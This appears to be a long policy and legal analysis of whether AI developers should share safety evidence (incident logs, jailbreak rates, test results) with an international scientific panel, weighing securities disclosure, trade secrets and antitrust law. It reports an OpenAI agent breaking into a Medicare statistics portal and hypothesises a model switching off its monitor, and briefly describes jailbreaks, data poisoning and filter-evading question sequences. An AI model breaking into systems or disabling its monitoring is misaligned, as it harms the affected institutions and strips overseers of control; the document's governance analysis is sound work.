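On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed a public address for cybersecurity tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there saw the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

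Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it contacted those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

OpenAI reported a breach that nobody had noticed, and then faced a public hearing, a government task force and a review of whether it had broken Australian law. But the anger was largely about the delay in reporting, so a lawyer would be wrong to treat the case as a reason for silence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. Kwon said it would have been better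 to inform people "even with partial information". OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of such incidents. Keeping them all secret would have depended on none of those organizations ever checking its logs and no employee ever talking.

The delay still matters for panel design. Lawyers ordinarily advise companies to wait until they understand the facts, because an early statement may be wrong and a claimant can quote it later. A panel that asks for incident reports within days is asking for the documents that lawyers have had the least time to check.

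### What a stock listing changes

Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026, the day the FTC demanded its executives' testimony. The company warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Listed companies have to consider whether evidence about a model would move their share price.

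Lawyers are likely to raise Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted it in 2000 to stop companies from tipping off favoured investors. If a listed company deliberately gives important non-public information to certain people, it must publish the information at the same time. The rule mainly covers disclosures to brokers, investment advisers, funds, and shareholders who might foreseeably trade on the information.

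The rule against selective disclosure is a weak reason to refuse to share evidence with a panel. It does not cover most scientists, though a panel member might own the developer's shares. It also exempts anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. A member who traded on the information could face an insider-trading case. A panel could deal with most of these problems by having members report their shareholdings and by having members and staff sign confidentiality terms that also cover drafts. The final report would reach all readers at once, so publishing it would not be selective disclosure.

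Statements to investors are a more serious problem. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* paraphrases Anthropic's filing as warning that its safeguards "may be circumvented, outdated or inadvertently disabled". If a company has already seen its model disable a safeguard, the word "may" could mislead investors by presenting a known event as a possibility. People who buy shares under a misleading registration statement can sue without proving that the company intended to deceive them. For later statements, they generally have to prove intent or recklessness, and an internal memo is good evidence of either.

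Google's parent company, Alphabet, faced roughly this situation in 2018, when Google discovered that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' data. Staff warned executives in an internal memo that disclosure would probably attract regulators' attention. Alphabet then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The *Wall Street Journal* obtained the memo, investors sued, and in 2021 a federal appeals court let important parts of their case proceed. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle.

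Anthropic's filing mentions recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), which reduces this risk somewhat. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". If a developer gave scientists a blunt account of a danger and investors a mild one, a claimant would compare the two. The developer's lawyers would want the accounts to match. They might make the filing blunter, or they might make the evidence for the panel too vague to be useful.

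### When concealment costs more

Alphabet's settlement also supports sharing, because the memo became part of the dispute even though the company had kept quiet about it. A jury may punish a company more severely for hiding a danger than for failing to prevent it. Whether a company is better off staying silent depends largely on how likely the document is to surface anyway.

Suppose the engineer's memo would cost the developer $100 million in damages if it reached a court, and sharing it with a panel makes the chance of this 50%. The expected cost of sharing is then $50 million. Withholding the memo lowers the chance that it reaches a court, but a jury that sees it would add a penalty for concealment. If the chance is 40%, a $25 million penalty makes withholding cost as much as sharing, because 40% of $125 million is also $50 million. If the chance is 5%, the penalty would have to be $900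 million for the costs to be equal.

The legal case against sharing is weaker after an incident has become public, because investigators are already asking for the documents and a panel's copy adds little to the chance that they will surface. The administration has also told AI companies to notify it of incidents immediately, which leaves them less to hide. The general counsel has a better case for withholding when a test revealed a weakness that has harmed nobody and that no outsider suspects. A safe harbour would matter most for such findings, which would also be the most useful to a panel because it could warn governments before any harm occurred.

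The calculation also assumes, in favor of sharing, that telling a panel removes the whole penalty for concealment, but a jury may still impose some of it. If the developer told scientists in April that the model could disable its monitor, and told its customers nothing before the August break-in, the hospital's lawyers would ask why it had warned the scientists but not the hospital. A general counsel who agrees to share would therefore want the company to fix the fault or warn its customers first. The panel could then receive the test results and a description of the fix, while the lawyers' advice stayed confidential.

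## The case against sharing: trade secrets, rivals and fear of foreign access

A company's lawyers may agree to release a test result once the fault is fixed, but the head of research may still object because the documents could show rivals how the company fixed it. Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that some of the industry's secrets were a few lines of code worth $100 million.

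### What a rival could use, and for how long

Training methods are probably the most valuable trade secrets. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (since renamed SpaceXAI), told a court in its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that if rivals learned where its training data came from, they would immediately go after the sources they lacked. It argued that knowing the size of its datasets would help them find gaps in their own, and that they could learn from its cleaning methods which data it thinks improves a model. This is a litigant's account, but it is plausible, because a rival that copies a working method doesn't have to pay for the failed experiments that led to it.

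Other evidence is useful in different ways. The durations below are rough guesses.

| Evidence | What a rival could do with it | When most of the value is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods and data sources | Copy what works | When rivals find them independently, perhaps after one or two model generations |
| Compute use | Estimate the developer's costs and the date of its next model | Within about a year |
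| Private evaluation sets | Train a model on the questions, so that its scores mean nothing | When the developer writes new questions |
| Safeguard designs | Save on its own safety research | When the developer replaces the safeguard |
| Launch plans | Release first or undercut the price | On launch day |

Because model generations are short, a developer could make a leak of some evidence much less damaging by waiting before sharing it. xAI released Grok-1 in November 2023, Grok-2 nine months later, Grok-3 six months after that and Grok-4 after another five. Suppose a training method saves 20% of computing costs, and a rival that spends $1 billion a year on training would need nine months to discover it. Learning the method today would save the rival $150 million. If the developer gave a panel the document six months later and it leaked immediately, the rival would save only $50 million.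 The delay would do little harm to a panel studying long-term trends, but a warning about a new capability would come too late.

The same test can produce some evidence that does a developer little harm to share and some that could help its rivals. If a model solves 830 of 1,000 hacking tasks, a rival learns from the score how good the model is, which customers will find out at release anyway. The logs may contain the developer's instructions, the tools it gave the model and the model's reasoning on every task. A rival could copy the set-up and train its own model to imitate the successful attempts. OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning from customers since it released o1 in September 2024, and it named competitive advantage among its reasons. But a panel would want the same logs to check that the model hadn't cheated.

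### How a shared document stays secret

The United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), which include the changes made by the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, set two main conditions for a trade secret. The owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily learn it by proper means. xAI lists the kind of measures a court would look for: confidentiality agreements with all employees, secure storage, and access that depends on an employee's role and expires when a project ends.

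Article 39 of TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, requires member states to protect information on much the same conditions. The information must not be generally known to people who normally deal with such material, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The United States and China are both members, so an American developer has at least a nominal claim in both countries.

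A trade secret can stay protected after its owner shares it. Suppose a developer gives a panel member a description of how it trained the filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. If she has signed a confidentiality agreement, the description is still a trade secret. If she passes it to a rival, she has misappropriated it under American law, because she owed a duty to keep it secret. A rival that uses the description has misappropriated it too if it knew, or had reason to know, how she got it. The agreement would presumably cover what she remembers as well as her notes, since the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined* treats facts an employee has memorized as possible trade secrets.

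If a panel member has not signed a confidentiality agreement, the developer may lose its trade secret rights by sending her the document. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that disclosing a trade secret to people with no obligation to protect it extinguishes the property right. The developer could argue that the circumstances created such an obligation, for example because it marked every page confidential and she agreed orally to keep quiet. But its opponent would reply that a company taking reasonable measures to protect a secret would have asked for a signature.

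Even with a signed agreement, the developer cannot make rivals forget a description that ends up on a public website, though it can sue whoever leaked it. It may also struggle to prove that a rival did anything wrong. xAI accused OpenAI of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal source code, but a federal judge dismissed the suit for the second time in June 2026. She ruled that asking a new hire about past work did not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Suing over a leak from the UN Panel would be harder still, because UN immunities might block the case.

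### Monsanto and the value of a promise

TRIPS also protects test data that companies give to governments, but only when a government requires the data before approving certain new medicines or farm chemicals, so the rule does not cover AI test results. *Monsanto*, which concerned farm chemicals, is still the leading American case on what a government may do with the secrets that companies give it.

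Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed to decide whether the company could sell its pesticides. In 1978 Congress allowed the agency to use one company's data when assessing another company's product, and to disclose much of the safety data to the public. Monsanto sued under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation.

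The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. Whether the government had taken them depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data.

| Date of submission | What the law then promised | Would EPA disclosure or reuse be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific about safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy and exclusive use for designated trade secrets | Yes, if it broke the promise and Monsanto did not receive adequate compensation |
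| From 1 October 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients, but public access to most safety data | No, if the EPA kept to the new terms |

A criminal law already punished officials for disclosing trade secrets without authorization, but the court did not consider this a guarantee of confidentiality. It reasoned that without an express promise, a company in a heavily regulated industry had to expect that the government might one day publish its data. Justice O'Connor dissented on this point and would have treated public disclosure of the pre-1972 data as a taking. After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in exchange for permission to sell.

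A developer's lawyer would conclude from the Monsanto case that a promise of confidentiality must be explicit and must come before the developer hands over any documents. Even then, the case would be of limited help with an international panel, because the Fifth Amendment restrains American governments but not the United Nations. The court also offered Monsanto only possible compensation, without an order to stop disclosure.

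The 1978 law addressed one fear that AI developers also have by barring the EPA from giving data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies unless the company that submitted the data agreed.

### xAI's challenge to California

xAI relied on *Monsanto* when it challenged California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law makes developers publish a "high-level summary" of their training data covering 12 topics, including its sources, its size and any cleaning. It applies to systems released since 2022. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law would destroy its trade secrets without compensation, compel it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and leave it guessing how much to disclose.

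On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). But xAI had conceded that many companies' datasets overlap, and had not claimed that its own were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that the judge complained of "generalizations and hypotheticals". He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but that was not enough to suspend the law.

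LawAI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* argues that xAI therefore has to explain why its situation is different. The summaries may be easy to publish because they reveal little. OpenAI's lists broad groups, such as public material and data from partners, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI might have a better argument about its older models, because an AI developer in 2022 had less reason to expect a disclosure law than pesticide makers, who had long known that the government might take an interest in their data.

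The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. According to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that one judge also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force, and the lower court has paused its proceedings.

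The appeal concerns compulsory publication, so it will not decide what a developer may share voluntarily and in confidence. But Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could endanger other state disclosure laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. If those laws were struck down, panels would have fewer published documents and would depend more on what developers chose to share.

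The March ruling also suggests that when a developer calls a whole report a trade secret, a panel could ask which passages are secret and what a rival would gain from each. xAI told the court that consumers care more about how a model performs than about its datasets, and pointed to the test results it already publishes. A panel assessing risk would also mostly want test results.

### Readers from rival states

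Developers already treat foreign control as a security risk. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies whose majority owners are based in countries where it does not offer its products, such as China. It argued that authoritarian governments could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from its Claude models and train their own models on them. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to Congress that month.

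These statements are about companies, and UN Panel members serve in a personal capacity. But Anthropic's argument about legal pressure still applies to the Panel's two Chinese members, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens as well as organizations to assist intelligence work. A board could trust both members completely and still worry about what their government might ask of them. It may also find it convenient to cite national security when it mainly fears an American competitor. In the talks over embedded evaluators, the companies reportedly feared leaks to competitors, even though the evaluators were Western.

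Fear of foreign access is most reasonable for evidence that shows how to defeat a safeguard. Suppose testers find that a series of innocent-looking questions gets past the biological-weapons filter. The finding is short, and a reader could use it without computing power or engineers. Trade-secret law is little help, because damages can compensate for lost sales but not for an attack. The developer would want to repair the filter before telling a panel how to get past it, even if US law allowed it to tell foreign members.

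### What developers could show at little commercial cost

A developer loses almost nothing by sharing test scores for models it has already released. Sharing incident logs also does little commercial harm once the developer has fixed the fault and removed customers' details and the model's raw reasoning, although the legal risks remain. For safeguards, it could report how many hours testers spent attacking a filter and how often they succeeded, without sharing the training examples. Anthropic published the general method behind its own filters in January 2025, so it evidently saw little danger in explaining how they work. The conclusions of an unredacted risk report will usually be less commercially sensitive than the technical passages that support them.

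Access to unreleased models would be harder to justify, but the American and British institutes have had it since 2024. No leak of a developer's secrets from either is widely known, which is mildly reassuring. But even if one test in ten led to a leak, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing none in 30 tests, and a company might never learn that a rival had read its documents. Each institute's government can also vet and prosecute the staff, which no panel can do.

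Developers run a similar risk with their own employees. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. A company that trusts hundreds of engineers with a secret cannot easily argue that one more careful reader would be too great a risk, but it has a better argument against adding 40. If each reader independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking a document, the risk of a leak would be about 2.5% with five readers and about 18% with all 40 members of the UN Panel.

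## The case for sharing through an industry body, and the antitrust problem

A developer that worries about showing its evidence to 40 readers could show it to a smaller group. Developers would send test results and incident records to an industry body they trust, which would combine them and pass the findings to a panel. The panel might learn how often safeguards fail across the industry, but not which developer's safeguards fail most. Everyone who read the underlying documents would work for a company with its own secrets to protect, or for the industry body those companies fund.

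The most likely industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director urged American lawmakers to strengthen channels like the Forum's, arguing that this would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch". He was discussing US cybersecurity, but a developer could make the same argument to an international panel.

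### What the six members share

The Forum's members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after about a year of work with their experts and lawyers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three categories:

- *Vulnerabilities*, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data.
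- *Threats*, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and information about who is behind them.
- *Capabilities of concern*, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, skill at cyberattacks, and the ability to act autonomously.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, developing models safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, safety research, internal safety policies, monitoring, and finding weaknesses in a member's own systems. If Anthropic shares a new jailbreak, Google may test its own filter against it and generate training examples to fix any weakness, but may not use it to plan a cheaper product. The rule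 would be hard to enforce for capabilities of concern, because a research manager who reads that a rival's model has become much better at hacking can't easily ignore that when she plans her next training run.

The Frontier Model Forum says the first year of its information-sharing agreement went well. In February 2026, its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test sets for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that both a researcher and an attacker might ask. By May it claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

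Outsiders cannot check any of this, because neither document gives the number of items exchanged, names the company that contributed most, or identifies a safeguard that improved as a result. The six companies may trade jailbreaks every week, or they may have exchanged a few dozen and then stopped. The Forum could easily publish a yearly count by category.

The Forum also has only six members, all American. No Chinese developer belongs, and neither does xAI or Mistral, the leading French developer. The Forum said in February that it would try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. For now, a panel that presented the Forum's combined findings as the state of the industry would be leaving out Alibaba and DeepSeek.

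### Sharing without a duty to report

In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Companies share information voluntarily and continuously, often before anything has gone wrong, and learn from one another. They report to an authority after a specific event, because a rule requires it. The Forum argues that sharing quickly loses its value once members fear that it will lead to regulatory penalties, help competitors or expose them to legal liability. It concludes that taking part in a sharing scheme should not trigger a duty to report, because otherwise companies would "rationally limit what they share".

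Suppose the engineer has found that a model switched off its monitoring, and no one has been harmed yet. If telling the Forum also obliged her company to notify a regulator, its lawyers would probably tell her to keep the finding in-house. Without that obligation, five other developers could check their own models for the same fault that week.

This argument works well for near misses but is weaker for events in which someone was hurt. The Forum accepts that governments may require reports of those events, but it wants narrow definitions, written with help from the companies that would have to report, and deadlines that leave time for analysis. A regulator may notice that these positions also serve the interests of the Forum's members.

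The same argument makes it doubtful that the Forum would supply evidence to a panel. Its members share information freely because nobody outside can read it, whereas a panel has to publish. The Forum says it is exploring exchanges with "government partners", but it has not announced plans to brief an international panel.

### The pool against model copying

The clearest case of rivals sharing evidence came in April 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", the industry's term for training a model on a rival's answers without permission. Anthropic and OpenAI had accused Chinese developers of this in February.

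The report relied mainly on unnamed sources. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the full text that Hindustan Times republished. One unnamed source said US officials estimated the cost to American developers at billions of dollars a year in lost profit.

The developers had good reason to cooperate on this. Someone copying models on a large scale may spread accounts over several developers, so that each sees only part of the traffic, and they can all detect the copying sooner by comparing notes. Sharing a list of suspicious accounts also embarrasses none of the companies, because it implicates the people who opened the accounts. A panel mostly wants evidence that implicates the company supplying it, such as logs of its own model misbehaving. The copying pool therefore shows that rivals can build a working channel when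 an outsider is costing them all money, but it is little evidence of whether they would use one to disclose their own failures. The accused outsiders are also Chinese developers, so the companies would be unlikely to want the UN Panel's Chinese members to read how they detect copying.

Even here, the companies limited what they shared because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed them to tell each other, the same people said. They wanted the government to clarify this. Ten days after the Bloomberg report, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, would not comment on the pool. But he said that information sharing between AI companies was "certainly something that we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

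### What antitrust law forbids

Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, requires companies to decide for themselves what to sell, when and at what price. In the United States the main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement automatically, such as price fixing between competitors. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Anyone harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times the damage.

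Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It also covers decisions by associations of companies, and these associations may include the Forum. Companies can defend an agreement if it brings benefits that customers share, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The rule applies to American companies whose conduct affects the European market, and the European Commission can fine a company that breaks it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

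Exchanging information can break these rules even if the companies make no promises to each other. Suppose two developers are each rushing to release a model in March because each fears the other will be first. If they learn that neither would be ready before June without rushing, both can slow down, and customers wait three months longer for a better product. Similarly, a company that knows a rival's costs knows how far the rival can cut prices, and has less reason to cut its own further than that. The US Supreme Court held in *United States Gypsum* (1978) that such exchanges are not automatically illegal, and that their legality depends largely on the structure of the industry and the type of information. Courts worry most about industries with only a few leading firms.

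European law is stricter. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone operators, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a single meeting can be enough. The court also presumes that a company which learns a competitor's plans and stays in the market will take them into account, unless the company proves otherwise.

Good intentions do not fully protect an industry body from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because an association may not decide that competition itself is unsafe.

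A more recent European case is a closer parallel to AI. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen held technical meetings for years about AdBlue, a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. They had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but they let each other know that none would use its full potential. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, while Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of their other cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank. By analogy, AI developers could probably lawfully agree on a format for reporting jailbreaks, but they could not lawfully agree that a filter which stops 90% of attacks is good enough for everyone.

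### How a shared recipient can connect rivals

Competitors can also exchange information through an outsider they all deal with. Lawyers call this a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, with the outsider as the hub and the competitors as the spokes. It may be harmless as long as each competitor deals with the hub separately, but it becomes dangerous when each one knows that the others are sending their secrets too and adjusts its behaviour to the information it gets back.

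In July 2026 a US federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino-hotels over software that recommends prices, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The hotels allegedly gave the same software company their current, non-public prices and occupancy figures, knowing that their competitors did too, and largely followed its recommendations. Another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas in 2025, so the law is unsettled. In September 2026 the Justice Department proposed a settlement that would bar Pinnacle, a large landlord, from using software that sets rents with the help of other landlords' sensitive data.

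A developer that sends evidence to a panel on its own faces much less antitrust risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement between separate parties that restrains trade, and a scientific panel neither sells AI models nor has any reason to help developers avoid competing. If OpenAI tells the panel when it will release its next model and the panel keeps the date confidential, competitors learn nothing.

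A careless panel could still become a hub. The UN Panel's members include people from companies, so one of them might work for a competitor of the developer whose document is under review, and that member should not read it. The panel might also send contributors a draft containing everyone's figures to check for errors, which would give each company the others' secrets. It should send each contributor only the passages about itself. Developers could also create a problem before the panel sees anything, by agreeing among themselves which results all of them will withhold.

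### Missing guidance and a sceptical government

American companies used to have rough rules for exchanging data. In 1996 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the FTC, described a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and costs in health care. They would ordinarily not object to a survey if an independent party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each published figure, no company accounted for more than 25% of any figure, and readers could not work out who had supplied what. Lawyers in other industries came to rely on the safety zone too. The agencies withdrew the policy in 2023, partly because officials thought modern software could extract useful information even from old or combined data.

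In December 2024 they also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. In February 2026 they asked the public what should replace the guidelines. Comments closed in May, and they had still issued no replacement when aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* described the gap. One proposal from the consultation would have protected joint research by companies with up to 25% of a market. It would not have helped the Forum, whose members surely have a much larger share of the market for frontier models.

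The remaining guidance is a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, in which the two agencies said that companies could generally exchange technical information about threats, such as the signature of a piece of malware. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes it as a useful model for sharing vulnerabilities, but not for discussing the pace of development or release dates. A 2015 law went further and exempted some cyber-threat sharing from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also protects joint research ventures, though Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls this protection only partial. If a venture notifies the government, people who sue it can generally recover only their actual losses, not three times that amount.

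A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to object. In July 2020 six drug companies received such a letter within days of asking. It let them exchange information about factories that might produce antibody treatments for Covid-19, after they had promised not to exchange prices. The Forum could ask for a letter about sending combined test results to a panel. The department could later change its mind, and the letter would not stop a customer or a state from suing, though a judge might take it into account.

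Developers nevertheless seemed in no hurry to raise antitrust concerns with the government. Stanley Woodward, the senior Justice Department official in charge of antitrust, said on 17 September 2026 that his department was considering whether to update the 2014 statement for AI. He said that any frontier developer that wanted to discuss its concerns would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had said that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said the same day that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, which sounded to him like "moat digging". Both remarks are in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI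 Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

Ferguson was responding to a request that went beyond sharing evidence. Amodei's September essay had called for competitors to coordinate the pace of development. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a joint slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. Some smaller technology companies feared the exemption would entrench the largest ones, according to *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS).

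Sharing alone has had more support. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption for exchanging information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy models. Senators also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). Most of the antitrust experts who responded anonymously to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted official guidance or quick business review letters. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

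Developers have reason to keep the two ideas apart. On 18 September 2026, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow development. The complaint relies on Amodei's call for coordinated pacing and other executives' public support for it. No court has found that an agreement existed, but if the case goes ahead, the subscribers' lawyers will probably seek records of what else the companies have told each other, including through the Forum.

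### Six firms, jailbreak rates and launch dates

Suppose a panel asks the six Forum members how well their safeguards work. Each company has the same outside team attack its unreleased model, and records the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. The shares are 2%, 4%, 5%, 7%, 9% and 33%. Each company also submits the prompts that worked and its planned launch date.

The prompts are the easiest item to share because they resemble the technical threat information in the 2014 statement, and the other five companies need them quickly to repair their own models. The launch dates are the hardest to share because competitors would learn how much time they have before a rival's launch, and the dates aren't needed to fix a jailbreak.

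The rates fall in between, because they describe both a danger and the quality of a product. A company that sees a rival at 33% in February can guess that the rival won't launch in March. The company at 2% would learn it was well ahead and might cut its safety budget, much as the carmakers stopped competing on clean exhaust. But the company at 33% might be alarmed enough to fix its filter.

The companies could reduce the risk by giving the figures to a neutral custodian, such as an accounting firm or an outside evaluator, that shows members only the average, which here is 10%. The company at 2% can work out that the other five average 11.6%, but not which of them has the problem. This would meet most of the old safety zone's conditions, because an outsider handles the data, six companies contribute, and each makes up about 17% of the average. The custodian would also have to wait three months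 before sharing the average. If it weighted the rates by number of users, however, a company with half of all users would make up 50% of the average, and the others could estimate its rate. Because the safety zone no longer exists, meeting its conditions would make a lawsuit less likely to succeed but would not rule one out.

Averaging does much less to protect launch dates. If the custodian announces that two of the six companies will launch before April, each of those two learns that exactly one competitor also plans to launch by then. Waiting until after the launch to share the date solves the problem completely, because the date is public by then. A panel rarely needs the date in advance. If it wants to know whether companies finish testing before they launch, it can ask each one afterwards how many days passed between the last safety test and the release.

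| Evidence | All six firms see it | A custodian shows them only combined figures | Each firm sends it only to the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | Low risk | Low risk, but slows repairs | Low risk |
| Jailbreak rate of a released model | Fairly low risk, because outsiders can test it | Low risk | Low risk |
| Jailbreak rate of an unreleased model | High risk | Moderate risk, and low after launch | Low risk if the panel keeps it confidential |
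| Planned launch date | Very high risk | Still high with six firms | Low risk if confidential, but seldom needed |
| Past launch date | No risk | No risk | No risk |

The custodian should also avoid giving advice. If it told all six companies to delay any model with a jailbreak rate above 5%, and they all did, the arrangement would start to look like the casino software. A panel can safely publish its opinion that 5% is too high and leave each company to decide how to respond.

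### What an industry body might leave out

Averaging hides each company's results from its competitors, but also from the panel. In the example, the most important fact for governments is that one model fails a third of the time. This is hard to see from an average of 10% and impossible to see from a median of 6%. An industry body could report the median without lying, and its members would have good reason to prefer it.

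The members' agreement narrows the evidence further because it is about severe risks. Sharing under it would not give the UN Panel the records of everyday use that the Panel says it lacks. The Forum's staff would also have to tell the companies that fund them when a submission was too poor to pass on.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly planned another body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, they modelled it on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. A federal agency supervises FINRA, but the three companies meant to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If this body also became the panel's main source, the same companies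 would both set the standards and summarize the evidence on whether they met them.

A defender of the Forum would reply that developers also choose what to include when they write to a panel directly. The Forum at least has staff who can recognize a badly designed test, and it could get six companies to measure the same thing in the same way. If a company refuses to deal with a panel on its own, the Forum's summary may be better than nothing.

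A panel could accept such summaries if they gave the highest and lowest results as well as the average, without naming companies, and said how many companies declined to answer. It could also choose the custodian, or have someone it trusts compare a sample of the original submissions with the summary. METR's study of rogue deployments at four developers suggests that companies will accept an outside group in this role.

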